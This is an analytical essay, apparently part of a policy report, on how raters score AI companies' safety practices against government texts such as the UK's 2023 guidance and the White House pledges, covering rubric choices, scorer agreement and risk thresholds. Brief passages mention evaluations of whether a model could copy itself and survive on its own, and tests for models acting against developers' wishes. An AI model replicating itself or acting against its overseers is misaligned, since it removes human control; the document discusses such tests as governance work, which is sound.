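The main objection is that choosing one government's text is already a judgment, and so is deciding which items in it to score and how much each should count. Porter's history contains an example. Both the Corps and the Bureau of Reclamation, a rival agency, wanted to build a dam on the Kings River in California. A presidential directive made the decision depend on the balance of benefits between irrigation and flood control. Each agency had its own method of calculating benefits, the two methods gave contradictory results, and the fight went on for more than a decade.

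Raters of AI companies could face the same difficulty. Suppose that in October 2023 the Cambridge group had scored the companies on the White House pledges instead of the UK guidance. The pledges did not cover capability scaling, so Anthropic would have earned no credit for its Responsible Scaling Policy, which may account for its entire lead. Both texts came from governments, and a rater could have defended using either.

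The weights raise the same problem. Counting all 42 UK practices equally is itself a judgment that they matter equally, which the officials who wrote the list never claimed. The scorers of the White House pledges had to make similar choices when they split eight promises into 30 indicators.

If many raters use the same text, they could also all repeat its mistakes. In the nineteenth century, British actuaries defended their discretion against proposals for uniform rules of calculation in life insurance. Surfing Complexity's *Book review trust in numbers* (2024) quotes Porter's book on their warning that such rules might produce "uniform errors". The actuaries were protecting their own status, but they had a point. One of ten raters writing separate rubrics may catch a danger that the others miss, but if all ten use the same official list, their agreement is very little evidence that the list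 is good.

Basing a rubric on a government document still takes judgment, but anyone can compare the two texts and see what the rater included, dropped or merged. Raters who build a rubric with experts often publish their criteria too, but readers usually can't see which criteria they considered and rejected.

This is a reasonable defence of the choice of items, but it does little to justify the scoring. The scorer still has to judge whether a paragraph in a company's policy "maybe meets" a practice, because the source text cannot settle it. Porter similarly says that accountants' "gray suits" conceal many acts of judgment behind what looks like routine computation. A reader who sees only "Meta: F" in a headline sees none of these choices.

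### A list that is ready to use

The remaining reason is dull but probably important. Somebody else has already written the list.

The UK government published its guidance on a Friday, and the Cambridge group had released its grades by the following Tuesday, the day before the summit opened. In that time the group had to produce 252 marks, one for each of 42 practices at six companies. At least two people worked on each mark, which meant at least 504 readings. Fifteen people from different fields probably could not also have agreed on their own criteria in those few days, given that NIST had taken 18 months to develop its framework.

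The Midas Project's source text gave it a different advantage. The text had been public since May 2024 and came with a deadline, so the group could prepare its tracker in advance and release it on the day journalists were most likely to care.

None of these raters gives saving time or effort as a motive, though Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues call their work a "rapid review". MIRI's essay on the companies' policies, published on the same Tuesday, is a counterexample, because its author relied on his own standards, and a single expert can judge very quickly. He thought that the government's requests left out important things, such as independent risk assessments, and that none of the companies' policies was close to adequate. Even so, he used the government's nine areas to organise his comments on its requests, so he didn't have to devise a structure for that part of the essay. A ready list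 saves the most time for a group, whose members would otherwise have to settle their disagreements about what matters before marking anything.

### Signing a pledge and answering a question

Raters can adopt either government guidance or a pledge faster than they can write their own criteria, and both carry official authority. Only a pledge has the consent of the companies that signed it, but raters sometimes write as though companies had agreed to the guidance too.

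The Seoul signatories agreed to take specific actions by a specific date and to be publicly transparent, within limits, about how they carried them out. They accepted that outsiders would look at what they did, so a rater who reports that a company published nothing is holding it to a commitment it made. The signatories did not agree to letter grades or to anyone's view of what makes a good risk threshold.

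The companies in the Cambridge review had agreed to much less. The UK government asked them to outline their policies in nine areas, and they did. Answering a question about watermarks does not commit a company to using them.

A company can go further and endorse part of the guidance. In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, its response to the section of that name, Anthropic wrote that it was "heartened" by the government's support for the idea and would like all frontier developers to adopt such policies. After that, Anthropic could hardly object to being graded on capability scaling. But the endorsement required nothing new of Anthropic, which had already published its own scaling policy, and the endorsement does not bind Meta or Amazon.

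A rater can say that a company broke its promise when the benchmark is a pledge the company made, but a rater who uses guidance first has to persuade readers that the company should have followed it. Pointing out that a government wrote the guidance is only part of that argument.

A company's consent can also expire. The elections accord covered the 2024 elections. When that period ended, Just Security, an online forum on law and national security, called the commitments "an admirable start" but criticised their lack of concrete benchmarks. In June 2026, Verified Voting's *Open Letter re AI Elections* (2026) called on technology companies to recommit to the accord for future elections. Without that new commitment, a rater can't accuse a company of breaking its word over the 2026 midterms. A rater who uses the UK guidance doesn't need a new commitment, because the guidance never depended on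 a company's promise.

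## Does a government text remove the grader's own judgment?

A grader who adopts a government text doesn't have to decide which topics matter. The grader must still split the text into items, leave some out, and decide what evidence earns a point and how much each point is worth. These decisions are unusually easy to see in Wang and colleagues' scoring of the White House pledges, because they tried hard to keep their own views out of it. They tied each indicator to a verbatim quote from the pledges and published a reason for every score.

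The scorers turned the eight pledges into 30 yes-or-no indicators, with two to seven for each pledge, and applied them to sixteen companies, which made 480 scores. They used only what the companies themselves had published by 31 December 2024, which they found by hand and with Perplexity, an AI search engine. They ignored leaks, press reports and outside analysis so that each company controlled its own score. A company got a point for each indicator that its documents showed it had met. A zero can therefore mean either that a company did nothing or that it didn't publish what it did. Apart from the pledge on public reporting, the companies had not promised to publish such evidence.

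The middle columns of this table show the published results. The last column weights the eight pledges equally and comes from a longer first version of the paper, in which Salesforce had one point fewer.

| Company | Points (of 30) | Score | Score with pledges weighted equally |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 25 | 83% | 85% |
| Anthropic | 24 | 80% | 77% |
| Google | 23 | 77% | 72% |
| Microsoft | 22 | 73% | 74% |
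| Amazon | 20 | 67% | 61% |
| Meta | 20 | 67% | 63% |
| IBM | 16 | 53% | 44% |
| Nvidia | 15 | 50% | 42% |
| Salesforce | 15 | 50% | 40% |
| Cohere | 13 | 43% | 35% |
| Adobe | 11 | 37% | 35% |
| Inflection | 11 | 37% | 33% |
| Palantir | 11 | 37% | 31% |
| Scale AI | 11 | 37% | 32% |
| Stability AI | 11 | 37% | 30% |
| Apple | 4 | 13% | 11% |

The average score is about 53%, though the figure varies from 52.3% to 54% between and within the two versions. The six companies that belonged to the Frontier Model Forum scored highest, averaging 74%, against 41% for the other ten. Membership earned each of them two points for sharing information, but that explains at most 7 percentage points of the gap. Companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, and those that signed that September averaged 45%. Scores were lowest for security of model weights, where eleven companies got zero.

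### Splitting a promise into points

In the fourth pledge, companies promised to offer bounties, contests or prizes to people who report weaknesses, "or to include AI systems in their existing bug bounty programs". A company can keep this promise by doing either, but Wang and colleagues scored the two options as separate indicators, so a company that chose one got half marks. Adobe, Amazon, Google and Meta had added AI to their existing programmes and lost a point for not starting new ones. Inflection, which had no earlier programme, started one and lost a point for not adding AI to an existing one.

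The average score for this pledge was 34%, one of the lowest among the eight pledges. But eight of the sixteen companies earned at least one of the two points, which was enough to keep the promise on a plain reading of the word "or".

Splitting a text into indicators also means leaving some of it out. The heading of the seventh pledge is about research on societal risks, "including on avoiding harmful bias and discrimination". The scorers took their indicators from a later sentence, in which companies commit to strengthening their trust and safety teams, furthering research on AI safety, improving privacy, keeping children safe and managing AI's risks proactively. They used the first four of these commitments, none of which mentions bias. Adobe had published research on fairness in AI, which fits that heading, but the scorers did not count it as safety research and gave the company a zero.

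The number of indicators a pledge is split into then determines its weight. Public reporting became seven indicators and bounties became two, so public reporting counts three and a half times as much. The White House never ranked its pledges. If each pledge counts equally, Microsoft overtakes Google, because Microsoft did better on bounties and on the security of model weights, which together have only five indicators. Most companies' scores also fall. Neither weighting is obviously right, and the difference is small at the top of the table, but IBM, Nvidia and Cohere each lose 8 or 9 percentage points.

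### From "empowering" a team to a yes or no

The seventh pledge also shows how much a scorer may have to add to the text. In it, companies "commit generally to empowering trust and safety teams", which at most technology companies handle abuse of the product. The pledge doesn't specify what empowering them involves.

Wang and colleagues turned the phrase into a question about whether the company empowers its trust and safety teams, then wrote a rule for answering it. The company must explicitly identify such a team, and its documents must indicate that the team has adequate resources "and/or" the authority to address potential risks. The appendix to the first version requires both sufficient resources and authority. A company that funded its team well but gave it no power to delay a product could therefore pass under the "and/or" wording but fail under the appendix's.

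Only Google and Inflection passed, according to the published paper. Google's trust and safety team reviewed products before launch, and Inflection authorised its team to use a full range of tools to block malicious users. OpenAI had set up a Safety and Security Committee, but it failed because the scorers found no mention of a trust and safety team. Microsoft failed despite having a responsible AI council. Apple had a Responsible AI team but failed because it published nothing about that team's powers.

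The scorers made these decisions, not the White House. The decisions are defensible, because a rule that accepted any committee with "safety" in its name would be too easy to satisfy. But a scorer who cared less about the team's name might have given OpenAI the point.

Other rules were also stricter than the pledges. Companies promised to publish "the safety evaluations conducted" on major new models, including in areas such as dangerous capabilities where they could responsibly do so. The rule required the evaluations to cover severe dangers such as chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. IBM, Microsoft and Nvidia had published safety evaluations, but scored zero because none of them covered CBRN weapons.

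No company passed the indicator on helping citizens understand "the nature, capabilities, limitations, and impact" of AI. OpenAI and Microsoft had launched a $2 million fund for AI education among voters and vulnerable communities. Wang and colleagues did not give OpenAI the point because the fund's description mentioned AI's capabilities but not its nature, limitations or impact.

Wang and colleagues were much more lenient about protecting children. They gave Meta the point for its partnerships with Thorn and the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, two organisations that work against child sexual exploitation, even though they note that end-to-end encryption on Meta's platforms prevents the detection of such exploitation. Their policy on the vaguest items was to credit constructive steps that met a minimum standard, even when a company's other behaviour contradicted them. A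 stricter scorer could have counted the encryption against Meta, or a more generous one could have rewarded the education fund, without misquoting the White House.

### How often did the two scorers agree?

Two of the paper's authors scored every item independently, each supplying a source and a quotation. They gave the same score in 363 of 480 cases (75.6%), which the paper calls "substantial agreement".

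That sounds high, but two people answering yes-or-no questions will often agree by luck. Cohen's kappa is a statistic that corrects for this. It compares the agreement that two scorers achieved with the agreement they could expect by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 1 if they always agree and 0 if they agree only as often as chance would predict.

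Calculating it requires an assumption, because the paper doesn't report how many points each scorer awarded before they compared notes. The final scores in the table come to 252 points out of 480, or 52.5%. Suppose that each scorer had awarded about that share. Two people handing out points at random at that rate would both say yes 27.6% of the time (0.525 × 0.525) and both say no 22.6% of the time (0.475 × 0.475). They would agree on about 50% of the scores without reading a single document. Kappa is then

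(0.756 − 0.501) / (1 − 0.501) ≈ 0.51.

So the scorers' agreement was about halfway between chance and perfect. This result doesn't depend much on the assumption. If both had awarded 60% of the points, kappa would be 0.49. Researchers commonly call values from 0.41 to 0.60 "moderate" and values from 0.61 to 0.80 "substantial". These labels are only conventions, but "substantial" seems too strong here.

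The final scores are probably more reliable than this, because all four authors discussed each of the 117 disagreements and settled on a score. They also made their rules more specific as they went, which will have made the scoring more consistent but means they wrote some of the rules after seeing the evidence. The paper doesn't report a test in which new scorers applied the finished rules.

Wang and colleagues call ambiguity in the wording of the commitments, and in how they apply to each company, "a core source" of the two scorers' initial disagreement. Another source was that some companies published much more detail than others. On average, the scorers disagreed about seven of a company's 30 items. Only one point separates each of the top four companies from the next, so their order could easily have been different. OpenAI's 21-point lead over Apple is much more reliable.

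### Items that do not fit the company

The sixteen companies are in quite different businesses but made essentially the same eight promises. The pledge on watermarking and other ways to identify AI-generated material covers only sound and images, and half of the companies had no models that produced either. Since a yes-or-no scale has no mark for "does not apply", the scorers automatically gave these companies the pledge's four points.

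This helped make watermarking the highest-scoring pledge, with an average of 92%. It wasn't the only reason for the high score, since the companies that did make such models averaged about 84%. But it can have a large effect on a low-scoring company's total. Inflection made no such models but received four of its eleven points for watermarking. If those four items had been excluded, its score would have been 27% instead of 37%. Apple did have image tools and got none of the four points, which accounts for more than half of its seven-point gap with Inflection.

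The scorers seem to have been less sure how to score the pledge to secure model weights. Palantir, which mainly sells software platforms, gets all three points in the appendix to the first version, on the grounds that it is not a frontier developer, but zero elsewhere in the same paper. Its overall score is 37% without the three points and would be 47% with them.

The same three points probably explain why the published version gives the average score for weight security as 17% in one place and 22.9% in another. Of a possible 48 points, 8 is 17% and 11 is 22.9%.

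The scorers also had to choose which model to grade. They picked each company's flagship, which they took to be its most prominent or capable model. For Microsoft they chose Phi-4, a small model of its own, rather than the OpenAI models it also offers customers. Microsoft's July 2023 pledges on particular models covered only those more powerful overall than GPT-4 and its contemporaries, so Phi-4 was doubtfully in scope. Microsoft still lost a point because its report on Phi-4 had no CBRN evaluations.

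Wang and colleagues recommend that governments tailor future commitments to each company or its role in the industry, and specify what evidence would show that a company has kept them. The people who write the commitments would then make many of these decisions instead of the graders.

### The same trouble with the UK guidance

Graders using the UK's more detailed document also faced these problems. Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues wanted future editions to tighten the item on safety research, which all six companies had passed. Wang and colleagues wrote a narrower rule for a nearly identical item in the White House rubric, requiring a company to produce research, or tools for safeguards and safety evaluations. The same six companies passed again. Adobe, Inflection, Palantir and Stability AI failed, so the item can separate some companies, but it doesn't separate the leading ones from each other.

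Companies can misread a text too. Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues found that Anthropic left out how it collected and audited its training data, apparently because it had misread the UK heading on data controls. The low mark accurately describes what Anthropic wrote, but it is poor evidence of how the company handled its training data. A grader who had asked the company about this might have given a different mark.

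### Choosing seven practices out of 27

The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy's 2024 study of Anthropic's scaling policy used judgment more openly. Anderson-Samways and colleagues wanted to examine capability scaling more closely than the Cambridge group had been able to. They counted 27 specific recommendations on the subject within the UK's broader practices. Four of the institute's researchers then each picked the six they considered essential. A recommendation was essential if a scaling policy without it would fail to reduce catastrophic risk significantly.

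They discussed their differences and kept the recommendations that at least half of them thought essential. That left eight, and they combined two about risk thresholds to make seven. The study gives a reason for including each one, but not for excluding the other 19. It also doesn't report which choices were unanimous and which had only two supporters.

They gave no scores, only a written assessment under each of the seven headings:

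- **Risk assessment:** they praised Anthropic for combining forecasts of what future models could do with tests of current ones, but warned that tests can underestimate a model's abilities.
- **Monitoring:** Anthropic tested models every three months during training and after each fourfold increase in computing power. Its monitoring after release seemed to consist only of automated detection.
- **Risk thresholds:** phrases such as a "significant increase" in risk were too vague, because experts could easily disagree about whether a model had crossed the line. The study proposed numerical limits instead.
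- **Conditions for continuing:** Anthropic promised to keep reducing a risk until it fell below a target, rather than just to carry out a list of steps. The researchers wanted other companies to do the same.
- **Telling governments:** the policy mentioned this only for an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state recklessly building a dangerous model.
- **Pausing:** Anthropic had committed to plan for a pause in development, which the researchers also recommended to others.
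- **Outside checks:** the policy called for external audits only at the fourth of Anthropic's safety levels, its tiers of increasing danger. The researchers wanted them from the third.

The Cambridge group had praised Anthropic on capability scaling and said in general terms that it should share more information with outside auditors and governments. The institute's researchers could say which commitments the scaling policy lacked and at which safety level outside checks should begin. Their written assessment is more useful to a company that wants to improve its policy, but it would be harder to use for ranking six companies.

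The researchers used their own test to choose seven recommendations that the government had written. Their study focused mainly on safety and security risks from advanced models. Four people more worried about discrimination might have chosen a different seven from the same list, and could equally have called the result a comparison with UK guidance.

### What can readers check?

Text-based grading is usually defended on the grounds that readers can see where the graders used judgment. This is largely true of the White House scores. A reader can find the word "or" in the fourth pledge, see that the scorers gave separate points for the two options, and recalculate the result. Because the reasons for the scores are published, readers can also find a mistake about Salesforce that they couldn't have found from a letter grade alone. The appendix to the first version gives Salesforce the point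 for empowering its trust and safety team, because it had funded staff to work on trust and responsible AI, but the main text names only Google and Inflection as having earned that point.

The UK review's open spreadsheet offers something similar. But checking takes work, because the published White House paper is abridged and readers have to look elsewhere for the reasons behind individual scores. Few people who see a company's percentage in a news story will look for them.

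Published reasons also can't settle every dispute. Meta says it has kept its promise on information sharing by publishing material about its models' capabilities and limitations. Wang and colleagues disagree because they counted only information that goes beyond public disclosure. The pledge is to "work toward information sharing among companies and governments", and it doesn't say whether the information must be private. The scorers' reading makes good sense, since a separate pledge already covers public reporting. But Meta can quote the same sentence in its defence, and only the White House could have said which reading it intended.

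## What does a rating miss when its source text is silent or out of date?

A company that met all 42 practices in the UK's 2023 guidance would score 100%, even if it had no policy to protect whistleblowers and sold its models to armed forces with no published limits on their use. This is because the guidance covers neither subject. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) has three indicators on whistleblowing and one on military use. If the UK guidance had included four more practices on these subjects, worth 2 points each, the same company would have scored 84 out of 92, or 91%.

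A subject that the source text omits doesn't count toward the maximum score, so the omission doesn't show in the percentage. If every company is equally bad at that subject, all their scores are too high but their ranking is still right. But the ranking is also wrong if one company is much better at it than the rest.

### Thresholds without numbers

The UK government asks companies to set risk thresholds in advance that are specific enough that "multiple observers with access to the same information would agree" on whether a model had reached one. Companies can express these thresholds in numbers or in words, and the government suggests no figure. A rater who follows this guidance can therefore reward a company for having a threshold, but has no basis for marking the company down if the threshold is too lax. A company that would accept a one-in-ten chance of disaster each year could earn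 the same 2 points as one that would accept a one-in-a-million chance.

The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy tried to fill this gap when it compared Anthropic's scaling policy with the guidance. Anderson-Samways and colleagues borrowed figures from industries where catastrophic accidents are possible. Regulators there limit "societal risk", the risk of a single event that kills many people. They are often stricter about such events than about isolated deaths, because an accident on that scale usually means that safety has failed badly. The researchers looked at limits for events with 1,000 or more deaths, which roughly matches Anthropic's definition of a catastrophe.

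The limits come from a 2016 survey by Flamberg and colleagues. The most permissive was 10⁻⁴ events a year, or one event in 10,000 years. Britain's Health and Safety Executive set that limit in 1991 and later cut it to a tenth, though the International Maritime Organization still uses the original figure for some purposes. The strictest was 10⁻¹⁰ events a year, or one event in ten billion years. The Czech Republic applies it to hazardous facilities, though it may be unrealistic for many of them. These are maximum limits, and standard-setters often add a second, "broadly acceptable" level about a hundred times lower.

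The researchers suggested that Anthropic's fourth safety level should start at a figure within the range of maximum limits, and its third level at a hundredth of that figure. If a company picked 10⁻⁴ for the fourth level, the third would start at 10⁻⁶, or one event in a million years. Both figures refer to the risk before safeguards, so a model that crossed one would need stronger protection but not necessarily have to be abandoned.

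Anthropic's own provisional threshold was probably much higher. For misuse, the fourth level would start when AI became the primary source of risk in a major area such as biological weapons. The researchers took this to mean that the risk from AI would equal the risk from everything else. In 2017, Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie estimated that the chance of a bioweapons disaster killing more than 1,000 people, without any help from AI, was over 1% a year. On these assumptions, AI could add another 1% a year before the fourth level applied, which is a hundred times the most permissive limit in the survey.

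A relative threshold like this also moves when the other risks change. If advances in biotechnology raised those risks to 10% a year, the risk from AI would also have to reach 10% to meet the threshold. A company could also choose the estimate of the other risks that suited it. For these reasons, the researchers wanted absolute limits.

The borrowed figures are hard to use. There is no long record of AI catastrophes to calculate a rate from, and the researchers conceded that very low probabilities are hard to measure. They wanted companies to use descriptive thresholds alongside the numbers. Their proposal also applies to only one model at a time. Twenty models, each with an annual risk of 10⁻⁴, would have a combined risk of about 0.2% a year before safeguards, well outside the range the researchers started from.

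The researchers wanted a government or industry body to replace their tentative figures with standard ones. They argued that a single definition would make it easier for evaluators to agree on whether a model had exceeded the limit. They also doubted that one company's strict limit would achieve much if its competitors pressed on without one. A further reason, which they don't give, is that the strictest limit in the survey is a million times lower than the most permissive. Somebody has to decide how much risk of mass death the public should bear, and four researchers at a think tank have no mandate to do that. An industry body such as the Frontier Model Forum isn't obviously better placed, since its members would be setting limits on themselves.

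Later official texts still let developers define their own thresholds, at least in the passages that METR quotes from the EU Code and California's Senate Bill 53. The Code requires risk tiers to be measurable, but a company can measure what a model can do without estimating how many people it might kill. Anthropic's 2024 test for whether a model could copy itself and survive on its own set the threshold at a success rate of at least 10% on each of half the tasks in a set. Anderson-Samways and colleagues pointed out that this threshold is hard to convert into a level of risk to society.

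### Subjects the guidance leaves out

One of the UK government's 42 practices is to let independent outsiders evaluate models, and another is external verification of a company's scaling policy, for example through independent audits. The government also suggested outside audits of training data. Nate Soares was therefore only partly right when he wrote, in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's October 2023 essay on the company policies, that independent risk assessment was "glaringly missing" from the government's requests. He may not have been working from the full list, since he quoted and discussed a one-sentence description of each of the nine areas, and these descriptions don't mention such checks.

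But the full list doesn't contain his proposal for a panel of independent actuaries either. These specialists, who calculate risks for insurers, would estimate how much danger each company imposes on the world, and governments could use the estimates to decide whether to let a company continue at all. Under the UK guidance, outsiders test a model or check that a company is following its policy, while the company conducts the overall risk assessment and decides what risk to accept. A company can therefore earn full marks for outside scrutiny even if nobody independent has judged whether its total risk is tolerable.

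Soares also wanted governments to plan for the possibility that the leading companies stop because they can't proceed safely, while smaller groups are close behind them. A list of company practices couldn't cover that planning, because it isn't a company's job. He put Anthropic first and Meta last, as the Cambridge group did, yet considered all the policies inadequate. The omissions that bothered him therefore matter much more for judging whether 82% is reassuring than for deciding which companies did best and worst.

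Also in 2023, the Future of Life Institute graded the texts themselves, comparing laws, proposals and essays on twelve yes-or-no criteria. The UK guidance got five ticks, and Anthropic's scaling policy got the same five. One tick was for proposing specific safety measures. The other four were for not exempting open-source models, large language models or military AI, and for not calling for AI to replace humanity. The guidance got the military AI tick because it never mentions the subject.

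A cross can mean that the guidance omits a practice or that it recommends the practice without requiring it. The guidance got a cross for quantitative risk bounds because it has none. It also got one for third-party safety audits, which it recommends, because the criterion was whether a text makes them compulsory. The Cambridge group could still grade companies on outside evaluation even though it was optional, but it would have had no official figure to compare with a company's risk limit.

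The UK government lists the institute among those who contributed to the guidance, for example by commenting on drafts or suggesting practices. The institute evidently still did not get everything it wanted.

Three years later, the Future of Life Institute noted a broader omission in its 2026 index, which describes a company's strategy for existential risk as "not explicitly addressed in leading governance frameworks". Such a strategy is a plan for avoiding human extinction or a similarly permanent disaster as AI systems match or exceed human abilities. The institute graded companies on it anyway, and they got their worst grades there. A rater who took every criterion from those frameworks would have missed this weakness.

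The institute's claim fits the UK guidance, with a qualification. The UK list of practices does not include explaining how a company would keep control of a system more capable than the people supervising it. But the government did ask companies to test whether models act against their developers' wishes and to research ways to make models controllable, and it listed loss of control among the risks. Two of the institute's four indicators under this heading, on technical safety research and support for outside researchers, also overlap with practices on the UK list.

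### Open models and scaling policies

A source text can also favour some companies through its assumptions about how they work. The UK government states that its section on misuse "focuses on models deployed via API services" and that many of the methods in it are unavailable to companies that release a model's weights. Meta, for instance, could ban an abusive customer from its own service but could not take back a model that people had already downloaded.

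This probably lowered Meta's score. The misuse heading carries 12 of the 84 points, and Meta earned 40 points overall. If Meta earned 4 or fewer of the misuse points, then without that heading it would have scored at least 36 out of 72, or 50%, and received an E instead of an F. It may well have scored that low on misuse, since the scorers described its answers there as weak.

The low mark may still have been fair. Releasing the weights was Meta's decision, and the same guidance warns that a company can't recall an open model or stop people from removing its safeguards. If a model is dangerous, that lack of control is a good reason for a low grade. But the UK government also wrote that open access to low-risk models can improve safety by exposing them to wider scrutiny. A fair rubric would have to consider how dangerous the model was, and the scorers had no item for that.

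Anthropic, by contrast, benefited from what the guidance assumed. Within weeks of Anthropic publishing the first scaling policy, the government gave capability scaling its own heading, and the Cambridge group then graded Anthropic best on it. The marks weren't automatic, since the government wanted companies to tell the authorities whenever a model crossed a risk threshold, for example, and Anthropic's policy didn't promise to do so. A government writing about a new field also has to start from what exists. Still, Anthropic had helped to define good practice before anyone graded the company, and a company with a different but equally careful approach would have had to hope that the scorers recognised it.

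### Did anyone update the texts?

The UK government called its guidance a "snapshot" and wrote that it would need regular updating, but doesn't seem to have updated it. In May 2026 the online copy still carried only its original date, 27 October 2023.

Some items have aged in ways that affect scores. A published scaling policy set Anthropic apart in 2023, but the other five companies have since published their own. A rater who reused the 2023 rubric would find higher scores, partly because a once unusual practice had become normal. The government also made allowances in 2023 for the lack of public bodies to receive companies' information and for an undeveloped market in independent audits. A rater in 2026 would have to decide whether those allowances still applied.

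One advantage of an old text is that companies can't change it. The fifth UK practice is to prepare to pause development or deployment if a model reaches a risk threshold before the promised safeguards are ready. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute reported that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or abandoned pledges to pause unilaterally, in some cases by making a pause depend on what competitors do. A rater using the 2023 text could record that as a decline. If officials had revised the list the way they first compiled it, partly from what companies were already doing, they might have softened the practice to match the weaker pledges.

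The White House commitments outlived the administration that obtained them, but they last only until regulations covering much the same issues come into force. The companies didn't specify whether a state or European law would count, or what would happen if a law covered only some of the eight promises. A rater can still hold a company to the commitments, but the company can now argue that some of them have expired. Raters can also use the accord that six companies signed with Trump in September 2026, which is newer but covers much less.

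### A yardstick that raters cannot read

A more basic difficulty is that the US government's newest voluntary text does not publicly define the models it covers. The text is an executive order on advanced AI and security that Trump signed in June 2026. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), it sets up classified tests of models' ability to carry out cyberattacks. The director of the National Security Agency both sets the standard and decides which models meet it. Participating companies give the government access to those "covered frontier models" for up to 30 days before releasing them to "trusted partners". The order contains no criteria for choosing the partners.

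The White House finished a framework for the scheme around the start of August. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reported that officials went through it with OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and others on 4 August. Sources told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that it covers only closed models with "state-of-the-art" capabilities and national security risks, and that it doesn't clearly define "state-of-the-art". The American scheme therefore excludes open models, which the UK guidance treats strictly.

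Protect Democracy, a non-profit, sued on 1 September to find out what was in the framework, which companies were taking part and what legal authority the government had (Allen, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*). In early November, The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that the government had declined to hand over key documents despite an agreement in September. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026), a small news site's summary of the government's letter, lists 30 records totalling 60 pages. The framework is apparently seven pages long. The government's reasons for withholding records included national security and confidential business information.

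Raters may not get to see test results either. In June, officials told the Commerce Department's testing unit, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, to pause its public reports on models while the government carried out the order, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. The article relied on a Wall Street Journal story that cited unnamed sources.

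So outsiders can't turn this framework into a rubric the way Wang and colleagues did with the White House pledges. A rater could credit companies that say they take part, or that say they let the government test a model before release. But if a company did not submit a model, the rater couldn't tell whether the company had refused or the model fell below the classified threshold. A rater could add more items by using leaked descriptions, but readers couldn't check those descriptions and officials could disown them.

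The Federation of American Scientists proposes that NIST publish the criteria for trusted partners and that federally funded research centres act as independent assessors. If NIST published the criteria, raters could check whether a company's partners met them, even if the cyber tests stayed secret. But someone would also have to disclose who the partners were, and the government is currently withholding the messages that identify them.

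### Three remedies and what they cost

A rater can add items that the source text omits, as Anderson-Samways and colleagues did with numerical risk limits. The Future of Life Institute, which was never tied to one government text, added indicators on military use and major safety incidents in 2026. But a company can reject an added item as the rater's own opinion. Taking the item from another official text, such as the EU Code, gives it some authority, but the rater still chooses the text. Reporting two separate scores would reduce the problem. A company might get 82% on the government's list and 40% on the rater's additions, and a reader who distrusted the additions could ignore the second score.

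An easier step is to state the date of the standard. "82% of the points on the UK's October 2023 list" is clumsier than "82% of best practice", but it lets readers see how old the standard is. The rater should also date the evidence, as the Future of Life Institute did by closing its collection on 3 June 2026. If a government revises its text, a rater can score companies on both versions for a year to separate changes in the companies from changes in the list. The rater can do all this without taking a position on what good practice is. However, the grade becomes less impressive, since readers may wonder why a list from 2023 should matter, and subjects missing from the original list remain ungraded.

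Grading the source text as well sacrifices the most neutrality, because the rater needs its own standard for what a good text contains. On the Future of Life Institute's 2023 scorecard, the institute's own policy proposal got eleven ticks out of twelve. This need not be dishonest, since people who think twelve things matter will tend to put them in their proposals. But the only text with a perfect score was Eliezer Yudkowsky's call to shut down advanced AI development, and many readers who wanted better guidance from the British government would not have wanted a shutdown.

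A rater can avoid most of this by printing, next to the company scores, a short list of topics the source text omits, without grading the text itself. For the UK guidance, the list might include numerical risk limits, whistleblowing, military use and plans for systems that exceed human abilities. Choosing which omissions to list still takes judgment, but a reader who doubts the list can search the guidance for those terms.

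## Do ratings with other foundations reach different results?

A rater who doesn't use government texts isn't bound by their omissions, but has to give readers another reason to accept the criteria. So far, such raters have relied mainly on expert judgment and the practices of older industries where an accident can kill many people. They give AI companies much lower marks than the ratings based on UK and White House texts did, but rank the leading companies in a fairly similar order.

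### Seven criteria for expert graders

The Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, made an early proposal for grading by experts. *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) offered seven criteria for judging a company's safety framework and 21 indicators to make the criteria more concrete. Only four companies had published a framework at the time.

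| Category | Criterion | What graders ask | Indicators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effectiveness | Credibility | Would the framework keep risks acceptable if the company followed it? | 3 |
| Effectiveness | Robustness | Does it allow for uncertainty, for instance with safety margins? | 4 |
| Adherence | Feasibility | Is the company able to do what it promises? | 3 |
| Adherence | Compliance | Are staff likely to follow the framework? | 4 |
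| Adherence | Empowerment | Do they have the resources and independence to do so? | 2 |
| Assurance | Transparency | Can outsiders understand the commitments and the reasons for them? | 3 |
| Assurance | External scrutiny | Do third parties review the framework and audit its use? | 2 |

The credibility criterion is the main difference from a checklist such as the UK's. Graders look for an explanation of how the framework's tests, thresholds and safeguards would keep risk down, then for empirical evidence and expert agreement. A company could follow every recommended practice and still get a low grade. Alaga and colleagues raise the possibility that an ideal framework would go further than anything the UK guidance suggests and forbid training frontier models until someone could formally verify that they were safe.

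The rubric isn't entirely independent of governments, though. Its three categories roughly match the outcomes companies agreed to at Seoul: managing risks effectively, being accountable for safety, and being transparent to outsiders.

Each criterion gets a grade from A to F, and Alaga and colleagues advise against combining the grades into one. They point out that a framework with an F for both credibility and robustness would not deserve praise, even with an A for everything else. Suppose an A is worth 4 points and an F nothing. That framework would average 20/7, or 2.9, which is nearly a B. For raters who do want a single number, they suggest multiplying the scores for the three categories:

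(*w*₁ × effectiveness) × (*w*₂ × adherence) × (*w*₃ × assurance)

The formula multiplies the scores so that a zero for effectiveness makes the total zero. But its weights don't affect the ranking, because they multiply every company's total by the same amount. A rater who wanted effectiveness to count for more would have to square that score, for instance.

Experts could apply the rubric in a survey, ideally with more than 20 participants, and the organisers would average their grades. In a Delphi study, the experts would also read anonymous summaries of one another's reasons, discuss them at a workshop and then revise their grades, although some might defer to the most eminent participant. Auditors could gather more evidence by interviewing staff, reading confidential documents and watching safety tests, if the company allowed it.

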